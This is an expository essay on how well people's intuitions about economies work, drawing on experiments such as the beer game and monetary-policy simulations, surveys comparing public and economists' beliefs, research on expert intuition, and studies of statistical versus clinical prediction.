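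In pilot sessions, few players learned to control inflation. In that version of the economy, a rise in inflation did not fade on its own. Engle-Warnick and Turdaliev replaced it with one in which inflation drifted back towards its normal level, reduced the random shocks, simplified the instructions, and made the practice games longer in stages. Most people succeeded only after these changes.

*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) also used the harder kind of economy, but its players knew more. They were 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who had all taken a course in macroeconomics and knew they were setting monetary policy. They tried to keep unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent for 20 simulated quarters. At some point in the first ten quarters, a permanent shock pushed the economy off course, and the students had to notice it among the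 random noise.

The scoring took 10 points off a perfect 100 for each percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target, and students typically averaged 80 to 84. For comparison, suppose a shock raises demand in quarter 5 and the player leaves the interest rate at its starting level of 7 per cent. According to the equations, without random noise, inflation will be close to 9 per cent by quarter 20, unemployment will have fallen below 1 per cent, and the average score will be about 66. So the students' decisions clearly helped, though their scores fell well short of perfect.

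Students also did better in groups than alone. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, had already found this at Princeton, both in setting interest rates and in a guessing game unrelated to economics. In the guessing game, a computer drew red and blue balls from an urn that started half red and half blue and at some point changed to 70 per cent of one colour. Groups of five named the right colour 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for individuals, and needed no more draws to decide. The Berkeley groups of four and eight did about equally well. Making the best individual player the leader did not help.

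A Bank of England study, *Committees versus individuals*, found the same advantage for groups among students at the London School of Economics. Part of the advantage came from cancelling out one member's bad move. The rest seems to have come from members watching how the others responded and learning from them. Players in the beer game could not learn from each other in this way because they could not share what they knew.

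### When practice works

The central bankers and the beer players both seem to have followed simple rules, so simplicity doesn't explain why one group did so much better than the other. Sterman's benchmark was also a simple rule, and it performed very well with the right numbers in it. The difference is whether the natural reaction suits the system. When inflation rises, the obvious response is to keep raising the interest rate until inflation turns, and that is roughly correct. The obvious response to a beer shortage is to keep ordering more until the beer arrives, but this causes the glut. People can't tell by feel whether their natural reaction suits the system they are in.

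Practice probably mattered too. The central bankers rehearsed the whole game before it counted, and the Berkeley students played it 36 times. Sterman's players played theirs only once, so we can't tell from his experiment how much they would have improved with practice. But Cronin and colleagues report that learning in systems with feedback and delays is often slow and weak, even when people have many attempts, unlimited time and a reward for doing well. Practice seems to help most when the results of a decision appear soon and the player can tell that her decision caused them.

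This kind of learning is also narrow. The Bonn students who had to hit a new target in each round controlled the factory no better than the others, and were doing worse by the last round. They also answered fewer questions correctly, although they had seen more of the factory. The Montreal players carried the same habits into two different economies. All these systems kept the same equations throughout, so the players never faced the problem behind the Lucas critique.

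Telling people how the sugar factory worked improved their answers to questions about it but not their control of it, perhaps because a description of a system still leaves the player to work out what to do next. But Buchner and colleagues cite an experiment with a task of the same structure in which a simple rule for choosing the next move significantly improved people's control. The halfway rule for the sugar factory is a rule of this kind, and so is "count what you have already ordered", which would have saved most of the beer players a great deal of money. These rules are easy to follow, but somebody had to analyse the system to find them.

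## How accurate are everyday beliefs about the economy?

The players in the sugar factory and the beer game were new to those systems, but everyone has spent years earning and shopping in a real economy and hearing about it in the news. If that experience teaches people how an economy works, their everyday beliefs should be fairly accurate. Researchers test this by asking economists and people with no training in economics the same questions. They call the untrained group's views folk-economic beliefs.

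### What the public and economists disagree about

In 1996 the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University asked 1,510 Americans and 250 economists the same questions about the economy. The survey is the main evidence in Bryan Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). The first 18 questions named possible economic problems, and people rated each as no problem (0), a minor one (1) or a major one (2). Caplan reported on Econlib that the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.30. The groups therefore agreed slightly about which problems were serious, but one group's average ratings would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other's.

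Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases. Anti-foreign bias leads people to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Make-work bias leads them to treat saved labour as a loss, even though workers replaced by tractors could go on to make other things. Anti-market bias leads them to blame high prices on greed and overlook supply and demand. Pessimistic bias makes them too gloomy about where the economy is heading. Caplan's colleague Robin Hanson questioned the label "bias" in *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, published on Overcoming Bias. The label matters because someone who has never studied trade may simply be mistaken about it, and a lesson could correct that, whereas a biased person would resist the lesson.

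*Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) used the same survey to test whether economists favour free markets because they are well paid and have secure jobs. Their answers were not similar to those of other well-paid people with secure jobs, and Caplan concluded that self-interest does not explain the whole gap between economists and the public. Allowing for economists' ideology and party loyalties did not shrink the gap either, and if anything slightly widened it.

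Caplan argues that the direction of voters' errors matters more than their number, because random errors cancel out in a large electorate and shared errors do not. If 100 of 1,000 voters understand an issue and the other 900 guess at random, the 900 split about evenly and the correct answer wins by about 550 to 450. If 60 per cent of the 900 choose the wrong answer, it wins by 540 to 460.

A later comparison found gaps just as wide. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared how 41 senior economists at leading American universities and a representative sample of households answered 19 questions. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* reports that the shares agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. About three in four members of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, against 11 per cent of the economists.

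### Interest rates, taxes and oil

When people answer yes-or-no questions about policy, they can express loyalties as well as beliefs. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021) asked for predictions instead. Each person read a short scenario in which nothing changed and forecast unemployment and inflation a year ahead. They then made the same forecasts for a scenario with one surprise, such as a rise in the interest rate that the US central bank controls. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect the person expects the surprise to have, regardless of their general outlook on the economy. Everyone also received the current figures, so not knowing them could not explain much of the disagreement between people.

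The researchers ran the main survey in 2019 with about 2,200 American households and 1,100 experts, most of them academic economists. The table gives the share of each group that made the prediction most experts made.

| Surprise | Prediction | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil costs $30 more a barrel | Inflation rises | 84% | 71% |
| | Unemployment rises | 65% | 62% |
| Government spends more on defence | Inflation rises | 80% | 55% |
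| | Unemployment falls | 80% | 43% |
| Interest rate rises by half a point | Inflation falls | 67% | 30% |
| | Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Income tax rises by one point | Inflation falls | 68% | at most 49% |
| | Unemployment rises | 69% | 55% |

Households and experts nearly agree about oil. They disagree most about interest rates. A majority of households, 57 per cent, expected a rise in rates to increase inflation. On average, households thought a half-point rise would add 0.17 percentage points to inflation, while experts thought it would subtract 0.15.

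In the standard account, as in the economy the Montreal players ran, more expensive loans slow spending, so sellers raise prices more slowly and hire fewer people. In a 2021 follow-up survey, Andre and colleagues asked 2,126 households and 375 experts what they had been thinking about when they made their forecasts. Of the experts who considered the interest-rate rise, 68 per cent had thought of lower investment. Households more often thought that firms would pay more for their loans and pass the cost on to customers.

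That idea has some logic. Suppose a firm sells $10 million of goods a year and owes $2 million. An extra half a point of interest on its debt costs it $10,000 a year, which it could recover by raising its prices by 0.1 per cent, not far from what the average household predicted. But the household overlooks that other firms and families are borrowing and spending less at the same time, so the firm may not be able to raise its prices at all.

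The belief persisted through the inflation of the early 2020s, when interest rates were in the news for months. Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva (2024), in *People's understanding of inflation*, surveyed 2,264 Americans between March and May 2024, and again 57 per cent thought that higher interest rates raise inflation. Only 13 per cent gave the textbook answer for the effect on both inflation and unemployment. Some of those who made this error therefore favoured cutting interest rates to bring inflation down. Most respondents also believed that a government could reduce inflation without slowing the economy or putting anyone out of work.

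People may have noticed that high interest rates and high inflation tend to occur together, as they do when a central bank raises rates because prices are climbing. Someone who learns from which events occur together would notice this link but get the cause backwards. But Andre and colleagues found that very few households had interpreted their scenario that way, so this cannot be the main explanation for those answers.

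### Seeing the first step and missing the next

In most of these cases the public correctly describes the direct effect of a change. A "Buy American" rule does bring orders to American steelworks. The economists are thinking about the adjustments, such as carmakers that pay more for steel and sell fewer cars, or foreign governments that retaliate against American exports. Andre and colleagues describe household forecasting as "a patchwork of partial equilibrium responses", meaning that people follow single effects without combining them. For example, 10 per cent of the experts who considered the oil shock mentioned, unprompted, that the central bank would react to it, while virtually no households did.

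An experiment can show whether missing the adjustment changes how people vote. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster (2018) had people play a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly and all do badly as a result, and then vote on whether to change the rules. Two fishermen who share a lake face a problem of the same kind. These are their earnings, with invented numbers:

| | Other fishes lightly | Other fishes heavily |
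|---|---|---|
| You fish lightly | 9 | 3 |
| You fish heavily | 11 | 5 |

Each man earns more by fishing heavily, whatever the other does (11 against 9, or 5 against 3), so both fish heavily and earn 5. Suppose someone proposes a tax of 3 on heavy fishing. It would reduce the bottom row to 8 and 2, so light fishing would pay better in both columns, and both men would fish lightly and earn 9. But a fisherman who assumes that his neighbour will keep fishing heavily looks only at the right-hand column. He expects his earnings to fall from 5 to 3 at best, so he votes against a tax that would nearly double his income.

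In the experiment, a majority voted against changes that imposed a direct cost but would have solved the problem. Players also supported changes that offered a direct benefit but left everyone worse off. They underestimated how much the new rules would change other people's behaviour, and this mistake influenced their votes.

*A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) tests a way to win support for a beneficial policy despite this mistake. Only 27.5 per cent of voters supported a tax like the fisherman's, although it would have made them better off. Support reached 70 per cent for a reform with incentives designed to appeal even to people who expect others to go on as before. Most of the increase came from people who had misjudged how others would respond.

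People can also see the next step when a question directs them to it. Andre and colleagues surveyed another 1,521 Americans and asked some of them whether firms would face higher or lower demand after an interest-rate rise, before asking about inflation. These people mentioned demand more often and predicted lower inflation than people who were not asked about demand. The researchers conclude that people may assemble their picture of the economy "on the fly" from whatever comes to mind. Explanations do not always have as much effect. Binetti and colleagues showed half their respondents a short video about the trade-off between inflation and economic activity, but the video did not change their policy preferences.

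Households do notice some adjustments. When asked about higher government spending, 29 per cent of households, but only 14 per cent of experts, thought that people would spend less because they expected higher taxes later. This is close to Ricardian equivalence, which Scott Sumner's students found implausible when he stated it in the abstract.

### New houses and used cars

Housing is a good test of everyday economic beliefs because the same people can answer similar questions about other goods. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija surveyed Americans in cities and suburbs three times between March 2022 and May 2023 (*Online Appendix for "The Folk Economics of Housing"*, 2025). The first two surveys covered roughly 2,500 to 3,000 adults, according to *When 1 + 1 = Zero* (2022), published by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housebuilding. Respondents imagined that easier planning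 rules or better building methods had enlarged their region's housing stock, usually by 10 per cent over five years, and predicted how the prices and rents of existing homes would change.

Only a quarter to a third expected them to fall, while between a third and a half expected them to rise. Yet 50 to 60 per cent correctly thought that better fertilizer would make grain cheaper, that training more plumbers would hold down plumbers' wages, and that a free-trade agreement would lower the price of consumer goods. And 85 per cent said that a shortage of new cars would make used cars more expensive.

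The public can reason about supply and demand, and even about how one market affects another. Used-car prices had recently jumped by 45 per cent during a shortage of new cars that newspapers had covered heavily. But few people have watched a region's housing stock grow quickly, because the American stock grew by only about 0.7 per cent a year between 2008 and 2023. They do see that new flats cost more than old ones and that builders go where prices are already rising, so in fashionable districts they see new buildings and higher rents appear together.

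The studies that Elmendorf and colleagues cite contradict the everyday impression that new building does not lower rents. After Auckland allowed denser building across much of the city, rents were 20 to 30 per cent lower than in a statistical composite of similar places. In Germany, a 1 per cent increase in a city's new building lowered average rents by about 0.2 per cent.

Most respondents did not hold their belief about housing supply firmly. When the same people took more than one of the surveys, their answers on housing were barely more consistent than random guesses, and less consistent than their answers on cars and crops. Their views about blame were much steadier, and people who blamed landlords or developers for high prices in one survey usually did so again in the next. Self-interest does not explain the answers well, since owners and renters made similar predictions and more than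 half of the owners said they wanted prices to fall.

### Where the beliefs come from

In *Folk-economic beliefs* (2017), the psychologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen propose an evolutionary explanation for eight common beliefs, including that one country's gain from trade is another's loss, that immigrants take jobs, that the pursuit of profit harms society and that price controls work as intended. They argue that if ignorance were the only cause, people's errors would vary in direction, whereas these errors go in the same direction in many countries.

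According to a theory that Bendixen (2019) describes and criticizes in *Sense or non-sense?*, some economic beliefs spread more widely than others because they fit ways of thinking inherited from life in small bands. Like Hayek, the theory's proponents start from a world in which people exchanged things face to face with partners they knew and competed with other bands. They argue that people therefore evolved mental habits suited to spotting cheats, resenting those who take without contributing, and watching rivals. On this view, news of a trade deficit triggers the response to a rival group that is getting ahead, and news of a rent increase prompts a search for the cheat. Nothing in small-band life required anyone to understand a price that thousands of strangers set between them without intending to.

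Critics have replied that the theory is too flexible. One group of commentators pointed out that different combinations of inherited habits could explain each of the eight beliefs, and offered alternatives for several of them. When several explanations fit the same belief, the fit alone doesn't show that any one of them is right. *Not all folk-economic beliefs are best understood through our ancestral past* (2018) defends the ordinary explanation that people lack economic knowledge, and traces some of the beliefs to how people exchange things today.

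The philosopher and economist Don Ross, in a commentary headed *Folk-economics*, suggests that people may be extending what they know of everyday markets to the whole economy. They see that a household gets richer when it spends less than it earns, and infer that a country does too. They see that a shop is worse off when it loses a customer to the shop next door, and infer that a country loses when it buys from abroad. This reasoning works for the households and shops where people learned it. If Ross is right, people need not have inherited their beliefs about trade. They are making the mistake Forrester described, judging complicated systems by what they learned from simple ones.

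The housing surveys give some support to both sides. If evolution had left people unable to think about impersonal markets, 85 per cent of them should not have answered correctly about used cars. Recent experience seems to explain that result better. But people consistently blamed landlords and developers, while their guesses about prices changed from one survey to the next, which is closer to what Boyer and Petersen would expect.

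### Are economists a fair standard?

All these comparisons count the public as wrong when it differs from economists. Caplan's tests address the suspicion that economists answer as rich people or as partisans, but economists also share a training. In the follow-up survey, 88 per cent of the experts said they had drawn on their knowledge of economics, and 22 per cent of them named or described a formal model. Agreement among forty-one professors who learned from similar textbooks is weaker evidence than agreement among forty-one independent witnesses.

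Agreement among experts is stronger evidence where someone has measured the effect. Andre and colleagues compared the forecasts with published estimates, and the average expert came close to them on interest rates and government spending. The experts may already have known those estimates, but that is still a better basis for a forecast than something one recently heard about mortgages. The researchers found no established estimate of how an income-tax rise affects inflation. Households and experts disagree widely about that effect, and without an estimate we can't measure how wrong the households are.

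Experts also disagree with one another. While 67 per cent of them expected the interest-rate rise to lower inflation, 22 per cent expected it to raise inflation. Households that expect higher inflation therefore share that view with some experts, and economists have published evidence that firms do pass on some borrowing costs. Economists probably disagree less than their reputation suggests, as the Richmond Fed notes, but how much they agree depends on the question. The public's error is clearest where economists agree and measurements support them.

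Some of the gap between economists and the public may come from how each group interprets a question. Sapienza and Zingales found that telling people what the experts thought did little to change their answers, and they suspected that the public doubts assumptions economists leave unstated. An economist who calls a fuel tax a cheap way to cut pollution usually assumes that the government will return the money to taxpayers or spend it well. A driver who doesn't believe that may reject the tax without misunderstanding how prices work.

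Disagreement with economists about a policy can also reflect different values. Elmendorf and colleagues found that more than 85 per cent of their respondents supported rent control. In a separate poll of economists, 2 per cent agreed that capping rents in large apartment blocks would make middle-income Americans better off, and 74 per cent disagreed. But the respondents were saying what they supported, while the economists were predicting an effect. Someone could accept that a cap will discourage building and still want it because she cares more about keeping elderly tenants in their homes than about adding new flats. She would be mistaken only if she also believed that the cap would make housing plentiful. It is harder to defend the respondents as a group in this way, because they also rated price controls among the more effective ways of helping people get housing.

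### Where the public did well

Compared with published estimates, both households and experts on average underestimated how much a jump in oil prices raises inflation and unemployment, but households came closer. Many had bought petrol through several price shocks, and those who had lived through the 1970s oil crisis thought more often of rising costs and predicted larger effects.

The public's account of the recent inflation is also fairly accurate. Binetti and colleagues asked people to choose the two most important causes of inflation from a list of seven. Government spending, debt and taxation was chosen by 67 per cent, and 43 per cent chose higher production costs, which they attributed to the pandemic, oil and broken supply chains. Research on the episode has found large roles for government support payments, supply problems and war. People were less accurate on the details, giving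 foreign aid a leading role. And 84 per cent said that people on low incomes lose from inflation, which fits several studies showing that prices have risen faster for the goods poorer households buy.

Trade is a more awkward case for economists, because workers adjusted less than standard models predicted. Those models assumed that workers would move to new jobs and new towns when imports closed a factory. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) studied American districts exposed to competition from China and found higher unemployment, lower wages and little sign of people moving away. Other researchers have since confirmed that Americans move less after such losses than economists had expected. People in those towns who said that the jobs were gone and nothing would replace them may have been wrong about trade in general, but they had a better idea of the next ten years than the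 standard models did.

Ordinary people can also notice a harm that specialists have neglected. When Binetti and colleagues asked people for the most important consequence of inflation, 35 per cent chose the added difficulty of making everyday decisions, more than twice the share for any other answer. Economists have written much more about the uncertainty and price distortions that inflation causes than about the effort of replanning a household budget every month, which the respondents knew from experience.

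## When does experience make intuition reliable?

Living through several price shocks may have helped households judge the effects of higher oil prices. Psychologists have learned what kind of experience improves judgement mainly by studying professionals, such as nurses, firefighters and chess players. Their findings help show which economic judgements people can learn to make well.

### Recognizing a familiar case

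Herbert Simon described trained intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A small child recognizes a dog this way without being able to say how dogs differ from cats. Kahneman and Klein both accept this account. They cite an estimate that chess masters can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

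In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders choose a plan under time pressure. They expected the commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. The commander recognized similarities to earlier fires, and a plan came to mind. He then tested it deliberately by imagining himself carrying it out, and changed it if he saw a problem. He considered another plan only if he could not make the first one work.

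Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then taught the signs to new nurses.

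If trained intuition is recognition, its quality depends on the cases a person has stored, however much the mind can process unconsciously. Newell and Shanks, in The MIT Press Reader, doubt that intuition involves any hidden reasoning. In their example, someone who sees a cloudless sky and leaves the umbrella at home is unaware of any intermediate steps because there aren't any. They also describe how the journalist Malcolm Gladwell watched videos of married couples talking and did no better than a coin toss at guessing which marriages would last. In a small study, five raters with a checklist of emotions watched each half-minute of video twice, and their pooled ratings were about 80 per cent accurate.

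### Regularity and practice

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her better bets pay off over time, so she can learn which ones they are. Someone who practises for decades where no cue predicts anything will learn nothing useful. Even in a regular environment, people need relevant practice. An experienced fire commander may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding if he has never seen one like it.

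In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced disagreements about experts to the fields researchers had chosen to study. Those who studied decision-making had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts in unchanging subjects such as physics. He found evidence of real skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance by stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors. The skilled groups tended to face predictable problems, repeat their tasks and get good feedback.

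Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have this mixture of skills, which they call fractionated expertise, so it makes more sense to ask whether someone is expert at a particular task than whether she is an expert in general.

### Misleading feedback

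Early in the twentieth century, a New York doctor was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He made his diagnoses after feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands, so he was infecting the patients himself. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly linked to the judgement.

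*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a learning environment as wicked when the setting where people learn something doesn't match the setting where they use it. Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. She never finds out how the others would have performed, so she can't tell whether the test works. If she gives the people she hires excellent mentors, their good work will seem to confirm the test even if the test is useless. If the local university lowers its admission standards without her knowledge, what she learned from past graduates may mislead her about new ones.

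More experience may not correct these errors, because the new cases have the same gaps as the old ones. Failed entrepreneurs drop out of sight, so anyone who looks only at those still trading will overestimate the chance of success. A manager who tries a new process and gets bad results at first may abandon it and never learn whether it would have worked. The Lucas critique describes a similar problem in government, where patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another.

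### Where Gigerenzer and Kahneman disagree

Gigerenzer takes a more favourable view of intuition, which he regards as unconscious intelligence. In *We know more than we can tell*, he describes an experiment in which experienced handball players watched short scenes from top matches. When each scene froze, the players said at once what they would do. Some changed their minds after studying the picture for longer, but their immediate choice was usually better. Options tended to occur to the players in order of quality, best first. Experienced golfers also putted better when they had very little time, whereas novices did better with more.

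Gigerenzer also thinks that intuition needs feedback and does not carry over from one field to another. A professional tennis player may have excellent intuitions about her forehand and poor ones about investing her money. So he and Kahneman largely agree about when intuition works, but disagree about what counts as an error and whether people can learn to avoid it.

In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that Kahneman's research programme treated logical consistency and the rules of probability as a universal standard for good decisions. Gigerenzer would rather judge an intuition by how well it works in the world. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the two sides also disagree about whether a single event can have a probability. Kahneman's side can check a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of recession next year against the rules of probability.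 Gigerenzer holds that probabilities do not apply to single events, so someone whose forecast breaks those rules has not necessarily made a mistake.

Kahneman and Gigerenzer also disagree about learning, and this disagreement is easier to test. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, how many people various experiments would need. The experts' intuitive choices were poor, which Kahneman and Tversky took as support for their view that such errors persist despite training and experience. Gigerenzer objects that experiments in this tradition don't let people learn from results, and that people showed fairly good intuitions about chance in earlier experiments that did.

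Hogarth and Soyer's research gives Gigerenzer some support. After watching the outcomes of a random process one after another, people in their experiments gave quite accurate answers to problems that most people get wrong. But Hogarth and Soyer had built a kind environment, so the result does not show how much people learn from ordinary experience.

The dispute also affects policy. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer criticizes the argument that governments should steer people's choices because their biases are persistent and harmful. He and his colleagues reviewed more than a thousand studies and found little reliable evidence that these biases reduce people's wealth, health or happiness. This is a fair challenge when people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. But even if a tariff makes the whole country poorer, a voter loses almost nothing by holding a mistaken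 belief about it, because one vote rarely decides an election.

### Five economic roles

The table below compares how much five people could learn from the results of their own decisions. The fund manager's figures are averages from a study of real trades, and the other numbers are rough illustrations.

| Role | Number of decisions | When the result appears | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
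| Shopkeeper pricing strawberries | 3,000 in ten years (300 a year) | That evening | Weather, nearby shops |
| Trader | 25,000 in ten years (10 each working day) | Minutes or days later | News, other traders, chance |
| Fund manager | About 3,000 purchases and 2,500 sales for each portfolio | Months or years later | The whole market, chance |
| Central banker | 80 in ten years (8 a year) | A year or two later | Oil prices, taxes, foreign demand |
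| Voter judging a tariff | A few in a lifetime | Years later, if at all | Almost everything |

The shopkeeper comes closest to meeting both conditions. If she charges too much, she has strawberries left at closing time, and she can try a lower price the next day. But when the strawberries sell out by noon, she doesn't learn how many more she could have sold, or whether customers would have paid more.

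The trader gets more practice than the shopkeeper and equally quick feedback, but his environment gives him few useful cues. Kahneman and Klein say that predictions of individual share prices have close to zero validity, because if public information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Some traders will still succeed by luck. If 1,000 traders each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 of them would beat it five years in a row (1,000 ÷ 32) and have good reason to believe, mistakenly, that they were skilled.

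In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2021) examined 4.4 million trades that fund managers made between 2000 and 2016 in 783 portfolios, worth an average of $573 million each. They compared each purchase with buying more of a randomly chosen share that the manager already held, and each sale with selling a randomly chosen share instead. The managers' purchases beat the random ones by more than 1 percentage point a year, but their sales did worse than the random ones by about 0.8 points a year.

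The managers had almost as much practice at selling as at buying, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues point out that standard reports show poor purchases more clearly than poor sales. The managers also paid less attention to selling, which many saw as a way to raise cash for their next idea. One described deleting a share from their research list after selling it. The managers were over 50 per cent more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares with middling returns, a costly habit.

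The investors did much better when they looked closely at a share. On days when a company published its results, their sales of its shares did about 1.5 percentage points a year better than on other days. They made their successful purchases after long research, including building valuation models and talking to companies' managers, so this is better evidence for careful analysis than for gut feeling.

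An advantage of 1 point a year is also too small to notice by feel. Suppose shares' yearly returns typically vary by 30 points. By the usual formula, a manager would need about 3,600 independent purchases to measure her average advantage to within half a point (30 ÷ 0.5 = 60, and 60² = 3,600). That is more purchases than the average portfolio made in the whole study.

Many professional investors do not beat the market. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of actively managed funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 share index in the first half of 2026, and 79 per cent did worse in 2025. Fees don't fully explain this, since 67 per cent of accounts run for institutions in the same category did worse even before fees, according to the *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* (S&P Dow Jones Indices). Funds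 that do well also don't reliably keep doing well. The *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* (S&P Dow Jones Indices) found that American share funds in the top half stayed there over five years less often than chance would predict.

A central banker can learn some regularities, such as the way higher interest rates slow spending, but she gets few chances to do so. The committee that sets American interest rates normally meets eight times a year. If a rate change takes 18 months to have its full effect, the committee will have met a dozen more times by then, and oil prices and taxes may have changed too. Unlike a central banker, the Montreal students could play through a whole simulated economy in minutes and then start again.

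The voter is in the worst position to learn from experience, because she never sees the same country without the tariff. If a steelworks reopens, she may see it on the news, but no reporter visits the fifty factories that each hire two fewer people because steel costs more. Like the manager who sees only the applicants she hired, the voter sees only some of the results, and these make the tariff look better than the full results would.

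### Knowing a firm but not the economy

A person can have good intuitions about a company and poor ones about anything larger. Kahneman and Klein's example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. The distinction isn't absolute, since Baker, of Harvard Business School, and his co-authors found that mutual fund managers' trades forecast which companies would report surprising profits, and concluded that this was one reason the managers could trade profitably.

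Experience running a firm may not make someone's intuition about the whole economy reliable. When a rival opens across the street, a woman who has run a furniture shop for twenty years knows at once which prices to cut, and she is probably right, because she has changed thousands of prices and seen what happened. If someone asks her whether a tariff on imported furniture would create jobs, she may answer just as quickly that it would, because she would sell more locally made sofas and hire another assistant. That may be true of her shop, but running it has given her no practice in judging what the tariff would do to other shops or to firms that export.

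She can't tell from how sure she feels that only one of her answers draws on real skill. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and Kahneman had learned this himself as a young man in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training, and felt after each interview that he knew the man and could predict how the man would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

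## Does more analysis give better forecasts and decisions?

Records like those that exposed Kahneman's poor interview judgements also let researchers test whether a formula would have predicted better than the interviewer. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the existing comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that statistical rules almost always matched or beat the judgement of trained professionals. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for political events, inflation, share portfolios and bank failures.

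### Rules and professionals

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners who were up for parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job. He gave each man a point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

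Two prison psychiatrists also assessed prisoners. Their predictions that a man would keep out of trouble were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for Burgess's rule. Their predictions that a man would break parole were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the rule. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule gave a prediction for every man.

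Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from health and human behaviour. According to Recht, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of them, the two methods were about equal in 48 per cent, and professionals were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6 per cent. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons found similar results.

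Recht argues that rules win almost by definition when people judge predictions by their average accuracy. One common score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A rule that gives each man a 30 per cent chance scores:

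0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

Suppose an official sees the same records but forecasts 10 per cent on some days and 50 per cent on others, for reasons unconnected with who reoffends. His average score is 0.25, which is worse than the rule's only because he is inconsistent.

A professional can predict better than the rule by noticing something the records leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often their exceptions to the rule were right, and to ignore the exceptions if the rule did better without them.

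The result applies only to some questions. Recht points out that Meehl considered only predictions with a few possible outcomes, made from data that a machine can read. Whether a prisoner will reoffend is such a question, but what a government should do about slow productivity growth is not, because nobody has a list of the possible answers. The rules also go out of date as the population changes.

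### Adding without weighting

Statisticians normally use past cases to calculate how much weight to give each fact in a prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) showed that equal weights often work just as well. He first put the facts on a common scale, so that a test score out of 800 would not outweigh a grade out of 4, and then added them up. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

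| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The figure for the judges in the last row is rough because it comes from only 23 students. The amount of data helps explain why fitted weights won only in the first row. That study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients for each score, while the Illinois study had only 90 students and 10 measures, or 9 students for each measure. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases for each measure to beat equal weights.

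Equal weights do well partly because modest errors in the weights change the ranking very little. Suppose one university counts test scores twice as heavily as grades and another does the reverse. Even if scores and grades are unrelated, their final marks for applicants will correlate at 0.80. It matters most that each measure counts in the right direction.

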